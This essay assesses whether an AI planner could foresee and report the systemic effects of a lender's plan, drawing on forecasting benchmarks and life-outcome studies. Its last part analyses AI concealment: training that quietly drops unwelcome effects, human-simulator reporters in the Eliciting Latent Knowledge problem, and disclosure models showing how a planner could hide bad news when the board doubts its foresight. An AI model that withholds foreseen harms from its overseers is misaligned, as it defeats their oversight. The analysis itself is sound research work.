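A system could win all these contests and still be poor at predicting the effects of the lender's plan. In the contests, it answers questions that someone else has written, mostly about whether an event will happen within weeks or months. The board needs to know what its own decision would change over many years.

Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage over periods of years, according to the Hindustan Times. Capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this rigorously. Alexander is unsure whether they would beat thoughtful people on questions such as how mass immigration affects a society over several decades. When two AI systems put the chance of a treaty that his own movement is working towards at 1% and 2.2%, he concluded that the question was outside their expertise, though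 he admits that this looks bad. It is hard to say whether he was right without a record of such forecasts.

Unprecedented developments are also hard to forecast, because skilled forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened. In a later post, Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, where past rates have been a poor guide. Some experts see this as a single run of bad luck, since the misses are all related. The effects of the lender's plan might be hard to forecast for the same reason if no bank has replaced all its loan officers at once.

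The same post informally describes how well AI systems handle conditional forecasts, based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute. In a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and seemed partly to misunderstand the concept of a conditional forecast. The researchers thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters but expected gradual improvement, and they were working on a better test.

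An AI's conditional forecasts can also be misleading when the condition and the outcome share a cause. In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the forecasting company FutureSearch describes asking Claude Opus 5 about a law to pause the training of the most advanced AI. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster causing over $1 billion in damage if Congress passed the law, and 8% if it did not. Its explanation was that Congress would pass such an unlikely law only after a great shock, which would also make the world more dangerous.

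FutureSearch tries to avoid this by telling its AI to imagine advising someone who is about to choose. The company says this works if one person is deciding, supplies the relevant facts, will decide soon and cannot easily undo the decision. The lender meets only some of these conditions, because its board decides as a group and can adjust the credit model after adopting it. FutureSearch sells these forecasts and gives no measure of how accurate its causal estimates are.

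The researchers who spoke to Alexander suggested a more laborious method, in which the AI makes a separate forecast for every combination of the common causes it can identify, then compares forecasts that differ only in the decision. In the earlier example of 100 possible futures, the AI would compare futures with a recession only with each other, and the plan's apparent effect on the town's employer would disappear. Ten yes-or-no causes would give 1,024 combinations for each choice, which is too many for a person to work through but manageable for an AI.

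### Experiments in a strategy game

Researchers can rerun a computer game, but not a town's history without the lender's plan. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested nine AI models on Freeciv, a game in which several civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The models read a report on the game at turn 60 and then forecast, for example, whether a civilisation would have more than 25 cities at a later turn. The average Brier score of the nine models, where lower is better, rose from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. At the longest range, the models did worse on average than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25.

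Lee and colleagues also ran two small trials in which they changed a saved game, either by giving a civilisation 500 gold or by turning it into a republic. After learning of the change, all nine models forecast more accurately on average. In a separate check, however, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360 when it learned that a civilisation had become a republic, while learning of a meaningless condition made almost no difference to its score. Lee and colleagues describe the trials as demonstrations. They also put some questions to ten people, too few for a comparison with the models.

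A larger experiment on the same game tested eleven AI models in 475 game worlds. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran each game with and without a change to find its real effect, $d$, and compared this with the effect that a model predicted, $\hat d$:

$$\text{capture} = 1 - \frac{\sum |\hat d - d|}{\sum |d|}$$

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting no effect every time scores 0. Suppose the lender's plan would raise a town's unemployment by one percentage point and the planner predicts a rise of 2.5 points. The planner has the direction right but scores 1 − 1.5/1 = −0.5, which is worse than predicting no effect.

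Most of the models had this problem. They usually predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but in the main set of games all eleven had a negative capture score, and nine scored below −0.3. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08. Depending on the model, 17% to 35% of the predictions with the right direction were more than twice as large as the real effect. The models also changed their forecasts about as much after placebos, which had little or no relevant effect, as after other changes. A planner with the same faults might list real side effects at several times their true size, along with others that would never occur.

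Better knowledge of the game helped a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on its own, but +0.13 with extra tools and a manual describing the game's rules and patterns from 447 other worlds. Chance events limit the best possible score to about 0.39. These scores suggest that the models' errors come mostly from not knowing how the game works, which developers can fix, although such a manual would be much harder to write for a town.

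Models that were good at ordinary forecasts were not always good at other tasks. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities such as treasury and population, but it did no better than chance at working out civilisations' hidden traits. In a small follow-up, another AI played the game with advice from different models. It scored slightly lower with advice from Kimi K3, one of the better forecasters, than when it revised its plans by itself, and higher with advice from Sol or Opus 5. A lender that chose its planner by ForecastBench rank might therefore choose badly.

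Li and colleagues report that their overall scores correlate with several real-world forecasting leaderboards at 0.79 to 0.95, though each comparison covers only four to six models. The game is also simpler than a society, because its civilisations follow programmed rules and don't change their behaviour in response to forecasts about them.

### When growth suddenly stops

Yes-or-no questions can hide errors that matter for a plan. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked 28 models for a range of possible values, such as how large a treasury in a game might become, and scored the whole range. Generally more capable models forecast better at 30 turns ahead (a correlation of +0.67) but worse at 210 turns (−0.42). They still did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games.

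The cause seems to be exponential growth that ends. More capable models were better at recognising this growth and raised the top of their forecast range to follow it, so the top was far too high when growth stopped. More capable models did worse on simulated epidemics, where cases grew exponentially and then fell, but better when the growth before the fall was linear. The pattern also appeared in 1,339 seasonal measles records from American states and territories before the vaccine.

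Recognizing that growth might stop did not always improve forecasts. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation, but it followed the trend anyway, and its central forecast was about seven million times too high. Telling models which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting reversed the pattern, but identifying the hyperinflations for them made no difference.

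Developers have since released stronger models, and for the real-world series Merrill and colleagues kept the reasoning of the models they tested to a minimum. But in the game the pattern was stronger among models that reasoned at length. Many systemic effects could develop this way. For example, lending based on a new credit model might grow by a fixed percentage each year until a recession stops it. A planner with an excellent record of forecasting lending one year ahead could still give the board a very poor range for the tenth year. ForecastBench plans to add questions in autumn 2026 that ask for a range.

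### Risks that nobody asked about

In all these tests, the forecaster receives a question. The lender's board might never think to ask about local knowledge, so its planner would have to raise the subject unprompted. Alexander expects an AI that forecasts much better than people to also be better at spotting risks that nobody has thought to ask about, such as a pandemic. This is plausible, but his evidence concerns forecasts on existing questions.

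*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* offers some indirect support. It reports that the better forecasting system differed mainly in how it examined its own blind spots and considered rare, drastic events. These habits should also help a planner find side effects, although the system used them here to answer other people's questions. Human experts found that the leading AI systems failed mainly in judging political and business leaders' incentives and whether those leaders would carry out their stated plans. The same weakness would affect forecasts of how rival banks or regulators respond to the lender.

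Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, which sells AI forecasts, told The Straits Times that the most advanced models can write their own questions about the future and estimate the probabilities of the possible answers (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). He gave no figures on how often those questions turn out to matter. A system can easily write a thousand questions about a bank's plan, but the board would also need it to recognise that the one about the builder who always pays late belongs in a two-page summary.

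## Which social outcomes and slow changes have proved predictable

Forecasting contests such as ForecastBench mostly cover events that a newspaper would report within a few months. The lender's plan would mainly change other things, such as how families fare, what borrowers copy from one another and how towns develop over the years. Researchers have tested predictions of outcomes like these too, with results that vary widely by the kind of outcome. Several of the studies also indicate roughly how much better a forecaster could have done with more data or a better model.

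### Six outcomes at age fifteen

A long-running American study follows several thousand children born in large cities around the year 2000. Its researchers have surveyed parents, carers and teachers, and later the children themselves. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, had 160 teams use the data up to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15: school grades, grit, material hardship, eviction, a carer's layoff and a carer's job training. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen, using

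$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the actual result for family $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the predicted result, and $\bar y$ is the average result among the families whose outcomes the teams could see. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting $\bar y$ for every family scores 0.

In a competition to predict six life outcomes, teams had 12,942 facts about each family and the grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The best $R^2$ for school grades was 0.19, according to Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. Because $R^2$ uses squared errors, the typical error was only 10% smaller than it would have been from guessing the average for every child. Across the six outcomes, the best entries were only slightly better than a simple benchmark model with four variables.

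Salganik and colleagues also found that the size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method, so teams with very different methods tended to make large errors about the same children. A slightly better algorithm would therefore probably not have helped much. The finding does not show whether anyone could have collected the missing information.

Brier scores would be hard to compare across these outcomes, because forecasts of rare events get low (good) scores even without skill. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* reports that 6% of the families in the teams' training data had an eviction and 21% had a layoff. Predicting the average rate for every family would score 0.056 for evictions and 0.166 for layoffs.

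### What the algorithms missed

To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below what the best algorithm had predicted, and the lead interviewer did not know which children these were. They split the expected error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

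$X$ is the recorded facts about a child, $Y$ is the child's grades and $\hat f$ is the algorithm. Irreducible error arises because children with identical records get different grades. Learning error arises because the algorithm's prediction differs from the average grade of children with the same record. Better survey questions can lower irreducible error in this sense, so irreducible error is larger than irreducible uncertainty, which remains after every feasible improvement in data.

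Some causes arose after age nine, too late for a survey at that age to record. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75, for a term in which he attended online school from the basement, where he often played video games. Bella's father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. In other cases the relevant facts already existed by age nine. Lola did better than predicted (3.75 against 3.04). When she was small, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning, but no survey question covered the neighbour. Hennessey did much worse than predicted (1.25 against 2.71). At nine, she described herself as "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview, she described physical fights and said that her mother sometimes called the police.

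A planner that could talk at length with every family might have found out about Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's home. If it had kept in touch, it might also have noticed Charles moving to the basement. For Bella, it could have done little more than estimate the odds that a parent would die. But these stories probably exaggerate how much extra data would help, because the researchers looked for children with surprising grades. Other children with a kind neighbour may have done badly. The researchers did not find, through the interviews, a small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

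Extra facts also make learning harder. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 facts to 1,000 and allowed them to interact only in pairs, an algorithm would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from 2,121 children. More children would reduce the learning error but leave the irreducible error unchanged. A superhuman planner might need fewer examples because it already understood a lot about how lives go. Lundberg and colleagues saw no evidence that any human expert has enough knowledge of this kind. This could mean that a planner could learn much that experts don't know, or that there is little to know.

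### Later attempts

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) studied the same children with far more computation in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*. They trained up to 15,160 models to predict each of 484 outcomes at age 15. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

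A few outcomes were much more predictable, including whether the carer was married to the child's other parent (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). These tend to persist from one survey to the next. A model that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine predicted the interviewers' height measurements as well as the winner from thousands of candidates. Across all the outcomes, the winning models improved on single-variable models by a median of only 0.01.

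Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and say that newer ones, such as models pre-trained on many tables of data, might do better. A Dutch contest was a fairer test of two newer methods. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some teams used a survey, with known outcomes for 987 people to learn from. Others used government registers covering about four million people.

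| Best model | Share of actual parents it identified | Share of its predicted parents who had a child | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |
| Registers | 64% | 55% | 0.59 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages, and a perfect score is 1. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high score easier to get. But the survey model also had a smaller squared error when both models made predictions for the same people. The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether they intended to have children. A model using only that answer scored 0.64. On the register data, a fine-tuned language model and another model designed for life histories both scored 0.57, slightly below a conventional method.

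Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best score any forecaster could get on the survey. They simulated people whose age, partner and intentions were known exactly, leaving only conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure to chance. The best possible score was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births they attributed to contraceptive failure. This is higher than 0.76, which suggests some room for a better forecaster. The true ceiling may be lower because the simulation leaves out luck in health, work and relationships. But biological data might make some of the events it treats as chance predictable, which would raise the ceiling.

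More records of the same kind would probably not close the gap, because the register model improved only marginally beyond about 100,000 people. Adding its predictions to the survey model helped more, raising the survey model's score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people for whom both were available. For the lender, this suggests that asking loan officers and borrowers what they intend to do could help more than adding another million payment records.

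Other kinds of data may help too. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) turned survey records into sentences and adapted a language model with 24 billion parameters to read them, so that knowledge from its earlier training could make up for a small sample. This is a sensible way to reduce learning error, but it gives the model no information about events after the last survey, such as a death.

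### Eight markets for the same songs

Births and grades happen to one family at a time, but when people copy one another, a small accident early on can change the result for everyone. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this with 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers, who could listen to 48 unknown songs and download those they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with zero downloads.

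For each song, they measured unpredictability as the average difference in its share of downloads between two worlds, taken over all 28 pairs of worlds. If a song gets 10% of the downloads in four worlds and 2% in the other four, 16 of the pairs differ by eight points and the rest don't differ, so its unpredictability is 4.6 points.

Showing people the download counts made success more unequal and harder to predict. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. Quality still mattered, because the songs that people liked best when they chose independently rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and the least liked rarely did well. For the other songs, almost any result was possible.

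Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the listeners could not remove this uncertainty, because every group had the same songs and the groups were indistinguishable. A forecaster who knew every visitor's taste and the exact order in which they would arrive could in principle do better, but no company launching a song could have that information. A planner that could change the website would have a more practical advantage, since hiding the download counts would make success more predictable without making the planner any better at forecasting.

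### How far a post will spread

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how often other users would repost each of 852 million Twitter posts containing links, using only information available before the post appeared. The best model had an $R^2$ of 0.42, or 0.48 for the posts with the most complete data. A user's past average number of reposts predicted the result almost as well alone as all the information together, and facts about the content added very little.

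They also built an artificial network of seven million users and ran eight billion simulated posts through it. They defined a post's appeal as the average number of further users each user passed it to. If every post had the same appeal, a forecaster who knew that figure and which user had posted first could reach an $R^2$ of 0.93. If appeal varied by just 15% between posts, the ceiling fell to 0.60, even for a forecaster who knew each post's appeal exactly. This is because more appealing posts can spread very far, and how far they spread then depends heavily on luck. In one set of simulations, increasing the forecaster's typical error about appeal from 20% to 30% of the true value lowered the $R^2$ from 0.8 to below 0.6.

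The 2016 models used only crude measures of content, such as the topic of a link's title. A current language model could use the full text of the article and might estimate its appeal better. How much this would help depends on how far the real limit on predictive accuracy is above 0.48. The simulations do not establish that limit because real networks are more complicated than simulated ones.

Forecasts improve greatly once a post has begun to spread. Martin and colleagues exclude these later forecasts from their test because someone deciding what to post cannot use them. The lender's board likewise has no early results to use when it votes before the plan starts. Such results could still help if the board adopts the plan in stages and keeps the power to stop it.

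### When many small errors cancel

Totals are often easier to predict than the cases that make them up. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter model whose predictions matched the number of reposts almost perfectly on average ($R^2$ of 0.98) but did poorly on single posts (0.34). In the study of American teenagers, scales that combined several survey answers had a median $R^2$ of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. The scale for material hardship, for example, averages 11 answers about hunger, unpaid bills and similar problems. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this difference because chance influences on single answers tend to cancel out when the answers are combined.

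They cancel only to the extent that they are independent. If a planner adds up $n$ effects, each with a typical error $\sigma$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of the total is

$$\sigma\sqrt{n\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)}$$

If a planner estimates 10,000 small side effects and is typically wrong by $1,000 on each, its total will be off by about $100,000 when the errors are independent. A correlation of only 0.01 between the errors raises this to about $1 million, because the shared part of the errors doesn't cancel. With perfect correlation, it would be $10 million. A weak correlation can easily arise, for example if every estimate relies on the same assumption about how borrowers behave. Estimating another 10,000 effects would not reveal a mistake in that assumption.

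Averaging the opinions of several planners doesn't correct the errors they all share. In the Dutch contest, the five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. Sivak and colleagues tried three ways of combining the best models, and none did better than the best model alone.

A plan's average effect can also be clear when individual outcomes are not. A tutoring scheme might raise grades by 0.2 points on average, among pupils whose grades typically differ from the average by 0.7. A trial that tutored a random half of 2,000 pupils would measure this benefit with a standard error of about 0.03 points. But knowing who had a tutor would predict individual grades with an $R^2$ of only 0.02. The low scores for life outcomes are therefore weak evidence that nobody can predict what a policy does on average. The obstacle for the lender is that a trial in a few branches cannot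 reproduce the effects of a nationwide change.

### Slow change in whole societies

If totals are easier to predict, national trends should be a good target. Igor Grossmann and many colleagues tested this in two forecasting tournaments, reported in 2023 in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. Teams of social scientists received past US data on measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, then forecast monthly values for a year from May 2020. Eighty-six teams entered the first tournament, and 120 entered the second, which was held six months later with newer data.

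On average, the scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical methods, such as assuming the latest value would persist or extending a straight line. They also did no better than the combined forecast of 802 members of the public. Scientists did better if they were experts on the particular subject, relied on past data and kept their models simple.

The human forecasters did poorly, but this does not show that the trends could not have been predicted better. A superhuman planner might have found better leading indicators or understood what the pandemic would do. A year is also a short period for studying slow change. An attitude that moves one point a decade barely moves in a year, so most of what forecasters have to predict is noise. The planner's advantage over straight-line extrapolation could be larger at ten years, or could disappear as new shocks accumulate.

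Expertise gave a similarly small advantage in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2022 with 169 participants. On 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

In 2023, Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters, and his colleagues published a much longer test in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. On subjects where specialists had no advantage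 at short range, accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead.

A likely reason is that a weapons programme takes years and needs reactors, materials and trained people, all of which specialists can watch. Borders, however, may change suddenly after a government collapses. The results suggest that knowledge can improve forecasts over decades when a slow process leaves visible signs, but they don't show that such knowledge is common. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that seldom change, so a forecast of "no change" was nearly always right.

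### Language models as forecasters of experiments

Experiments test a planner's foresight more directly than trends do, because a planner has to predict what a decision would cause. For the 2024 paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to predict 476 effects measured in 70 American survey experiments. A typical survey experiment shows people different messages and compares their answers. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which the model could not have read in training.

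The correlation shows that the model ranked the effects well, but it would be just as high if every prediction were three times too large. In later work with more mixed results, Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou had language models stand in for the participants in more than 150 experiments from psychology and management. The models reproduced roughly three-quarters of the main effects, but only about half of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. When the original experiment had found no significant effect, the models usually produced one. Similarly, models reacted to placebos in the strategy game.

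Survey experiments also leave out most of what makes systemic effects hard to predict. Participants respond within minutes and do not see how others respond, and no rival bank changes its policy. Predicting the results of these experiments is good evidence that a model can predict how people react to a letter refusing them credit, but much weaker evidence that it can predict what happens to a town where thousands of people have received such letters over ten years.

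Astral Codex Ten notes that Tetlock's 25-year study is evidence only about human forecasters. It suggests that the ideal test of an AI would be to remove all knowledge of modern events from a model and have it forecast them. The simplest way is to train a model only on text from before a given year. Songrun He and colleagues built a series of such models in 2025 and used them to predict the next day's share prices from news. Trading on these predictions was about as profitable as trading on those of a much larger ordinary model, which suggests that knowledge of later events had not helped the ordinary model much.

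Another project, History LLMs, has trained models on text that ends in 1913 and at several later dates, which would allow forecasts of slow social change over decades rather than next-day prices. But these models have only about four billion parameters and much less text to learn from, so a stronger planner might have foreseen the Great Depression even if one of them failed to. If one did foresee it, researchers would first have to rule out misdated training text, such as an old book with a modern introduction.

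### The lender's five effects again

Taken together, the evidence supports a mixed view: totals and mechanisms are often predictable when individual cases, timing and outcomes that spread by imitation are not. It fits both Hayek's distinction between patterns and particular events and the difference between a chaotic system's statistics and its path. Sorted in this way, the effects of the lender's plan look like this:

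| Effect | A good planner could probably predict | It would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lower lending costs | The yearly saving, within a small margin | Little of importance |
| Errors in all regions at once | That one model makes the same mistake everywhere, and a range for the losses | The date of the recession |
| Loss of local knowledge | The direction, and some early signs | How fast it happens, and which facts turn out to matter |
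| Borrowers adapting to the model | That some will do so, and which items are easiest to fake | Which trick spreads, and when |
| Failing firms and towns | Roughly how many, and which kinds are most at risk | Most of the names |

The cost saving is a total with a simple cause, and the lender has good records of it. The shared error also has a simple cause, but it removes the independence between errors that makes totals reliable. The lender's total losses may look steady from year to year until a recession comes. A planner that took this steadiness as proof of independent errors would give the board much too narrow a range of possible losses.

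The loss of local knowledge is a slow change with a visible mechanism, so it is more like a weapons programme than a border. A planner could count the officers who have left and test how much their replacements know about local firms. But nobody has measured such knowledge before, so the planner would have no past data to extrapolate from. It would have to forecast the speed of the loss from interviews or from the first branches to change over.

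Borrowers' behavior is the effect most like the songs. If applicants learn from friends or online forums how to raise their scores, luck may determine which trick catches on first. The planner could reduce this uncertainty by basing the model on information that is hard to fake, or by watching for any pattern that suddenly becomes common in applications.

The record on predicting outcomes for individual people suggests that the planner's best guesses about which firms will fail would rest mainly on persistent conditions, such as already being behind on debts. Averaging across firms doesn't help with a town that has only one main employer. The planner could say that a town with one weak employer is at greater risk than a town with twenty healthy ones, and perhaps how much the plan raises that risk, but could seldom predict whether that employer will close in the fourth year or survive.

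## If the planner foresees an effect, whether its summary will say so

A skilled planner could probably predict that local knowledge would fade after the lender's officers left, but the forecast helps the board only if it reaches the summary. A foreseeable effect can go missing from a summary in four ways:

1. The planner never works the effect out, because its goal doesn't require it.
2. The planner works the effect out but cuts it, to save space or because it rates the effect as minor.
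3. The planner's forecast uses terms that match no human concept, so no short sentence expresses it.
4. The planner leaves the effect out because mentioning it would make approval less likely.

When a summary omits an effect, the omission is a foresight failure if the planner never worked out the effect and a disclosure failure if it did. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose a planner is trained on a board's votes, and the board tends to reject plans that mention lost knowledge. Training may then lower the planner's rating of lost knowledge until it counts as a minor effect. The planner would leave it out of the summary under its ordinary rule for minor effects, and nothing in its workings would look like concealment.

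### Omission without a motive

Inspecting the planner's internal computations won't reveal an effect it never worked out. Inspection is more useful for finding out afterwards what went wrong. If records from before the vote contain a forecast of lost knowledge, the planner foresaw the loss and left it out of its summary.

Omissions are harder to judge because a summary has to leave out almost everything. *OmitEHR* (2026), which deals with AI summaries of hospital records, counts a sentence in the record as an omission only if it belongs in the summary but has no counterpart there. To decide what belongs, software trained on clinicians' past summaries estimates how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence.

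That standard is sensible in a hospital, where clinicians have long experience of what their colleagues need to know. It would work badly for systemic effects, because human analysts miss them. If analysts had mentioned local knowledge in one of 200 past reports on bank reorganisations, the software would give it a 0.5% chance of belonging in the summary and count leaving it out as correct. The method also ranks sentences one at a time, so it could leave out each of ten thousand small harms even if their total should come first in the summary.

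Omissions from a summary are also hard to detect, because there are no false words to point to. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests for them by changing the source. If a record says that 40 branches will close, for example, the method replaces 40 with other numbers, leaves the summary as it is, and measures how much this changes the probability that a language model gives to the summary. The change should be larger if the summary mentions the closures. The paper evaluates the method on 80 pairs of summaries, in which one summary covers a chosen fact and the other omits it.

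A program could run this test on each of a planner's ten thousand forecasts, but it would list thousands that are missing from the summary without showing which ones the board needed to see.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Asking the planner directly may not produce an honest answer either, depending on how its developers trained it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. It learns which predicted videos people like and carries out the actions that lead to them. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal and a video that looks perfect.

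To predict that video correctly, the AI must somehow have taken the swap into account. The swap is then part of its latent knowledge, meaning the facts it uses in its predictions but doesn't state. Developers could add a "reporter", a part of the model that draws on the same internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Because people don't know the right answers in the hard cases, developers can train the reporter only on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it stays honest in the hard ones.

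Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts what the AI has computed into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers in the easy cases, so they get the same training scores. In the hard cases, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe whenever a person would think so.

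Human labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 training examples, the human simulator copies their mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 980. Training on human judgements then rewards a report that looks right to people over one that expresses what the AI has computed.

The lender could face the same problem if it trained its planner's reporter on old branch closures that its analysts understood well. A human simulator would describe each new plan as a good analyst would after studying it, so it would leave out the effects that analysts miss, even if the planner's own forecasts included them all. The board would then get little benefit from the planner's better foresight.

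Even an honest reporter has to translate the AI's concepts into human ones. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, and an AI that records what is at every point in space. A reporter can translate by searching all the points for the diamond. They call the general problem of matching concepts ontology identification, and regard it as a crucial part of getting an AI to report what it knows.

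"Local knowledge" could be much harder to translate than the position of a diamond. A planner might represent it as several hundred numbers that describe how repayments in each district respond to bad news, with no simple rule connecting them to what an officer knows. But even an effect without a name usually has consequences that people can name, such as refused loans and closed shops, and the board could ask about those. Similarly, people using the SmartVault need to know only whether the camera shows what is really happening, and can know this without understanding how the tampering worked.

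Christiano and colleagues wanted training methods that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected any method that had one plausible way to fail. Their rejecting a method doesn't show that it is likely to fail. They thought a reporter might well learn direct translation, because the AI has already worked out what is going on, and said it wasn't obvious which kind of reporter would result from training.

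*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* gives some grounds for hope. Researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They applied linear probes, simple formulas that read an answer from a model's internal activity. The probes usually recovered what the model knew, regardless of what it said. The researchers could check the probes because they knew the correct answers, but nobody can yet check a probe's reading of what a bank's plan will do to a town in ten years.

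### What silence tells a reader

A planner may foresee an effect, be able to explain it plainly, and still do better by leaving it out of its summary. Economists have studied sellers and company managers who can also gain by withholding what they know. The benefit of leaving something out depends on what readers infer from the omission.

In a simple model, a plan's value to the lender is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The planner knows the value and wants the board to rate the plan as highly as possible. It can prove the value or say nothing, but it can't lie. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that under conditions like these the informed party discloses everything it knows, even when it is unfavorable.

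Suppose at first the planner discloses a plan's value only if it is above 0.8. The plans it stays silent about are then worth 0.4 on average, so it would gain by disclosing the value of a plan worth 0.6. Once it discloses every value above 0.4, the remaining plans are worth 0.2 on average, and it would gain by disclosing the value of a plan worth 0.3. This continues until the planner has nothing to gain from disclosure only when the plan is the worst possible one. Economists call this process unravelling.

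The finance researcher Kevin Smith gives a general proof in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. If the board assigned a value $s$ to plans the planner said nothing about, the planner would speak about any plan worth more than $s$. The remaining plans would be worth at most $s$, and less on average, so the board's rating would be too high. The only rating that avoids this problem is the lowest possible value.

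### When the planner may not know

Unravelling requires the board to be sure that the planner knows the plan's value. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. In his model, investors can't be sure that a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it, so managers with bad news can pass for managers with no news.

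Let $p$ be the probability that the planner knows the plan's value. If it does, it stays silent when the value is below some threshold $t$. If it doesn't, it is always silent, and such plans are worth ½ on average. The average value of a silent plan is therefore

$$s = \frac{(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12 \;+\; p\,t\cdot\tfrac{t}{2}}{(1-p) + p\,t}$$

At the threshold, the planner gains nothing from either choice, so $s = t$. This gives $pt^2 + 2(1-p)t - (1-p) = 0$, and the positive solution is

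$$t = \frac{\sqrt{1-p}-(1-p)}{p}$$

| Chance that the planner knows the value ($p$) | It stays silent below ($t$) | Plans whose value it knows and hides | Share of silent plans whose value it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

The more the board doubts the planner's foresight, the more bad news the planner can omit. If the board thinks there is a 50% chance that the planner knows the plan's value, the planner can hide any value below 0.41. If the board is 99% sure that the planner knows, the planner can hide only values below 0.09.

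As the planner's foresight improves, the share of plans whose value it knows and hides rises until $p$ reaches 0.75, because a planner that knows more has more to hide. Beyond that point, the share falls because the board's growing suspicion outweighs this effect.

These results bear on the dispute about whether anyone can foresee systemic effects. A board that believes social systems are unpredictable won't be suspicious when a summary doesn't mention the loss of local knowledge. If the planner does foresee that loss, the board's belief lets it leave the loss out undetected. The planner would find it harder to hide the cost of lending, because everybody expects it to know that figure.

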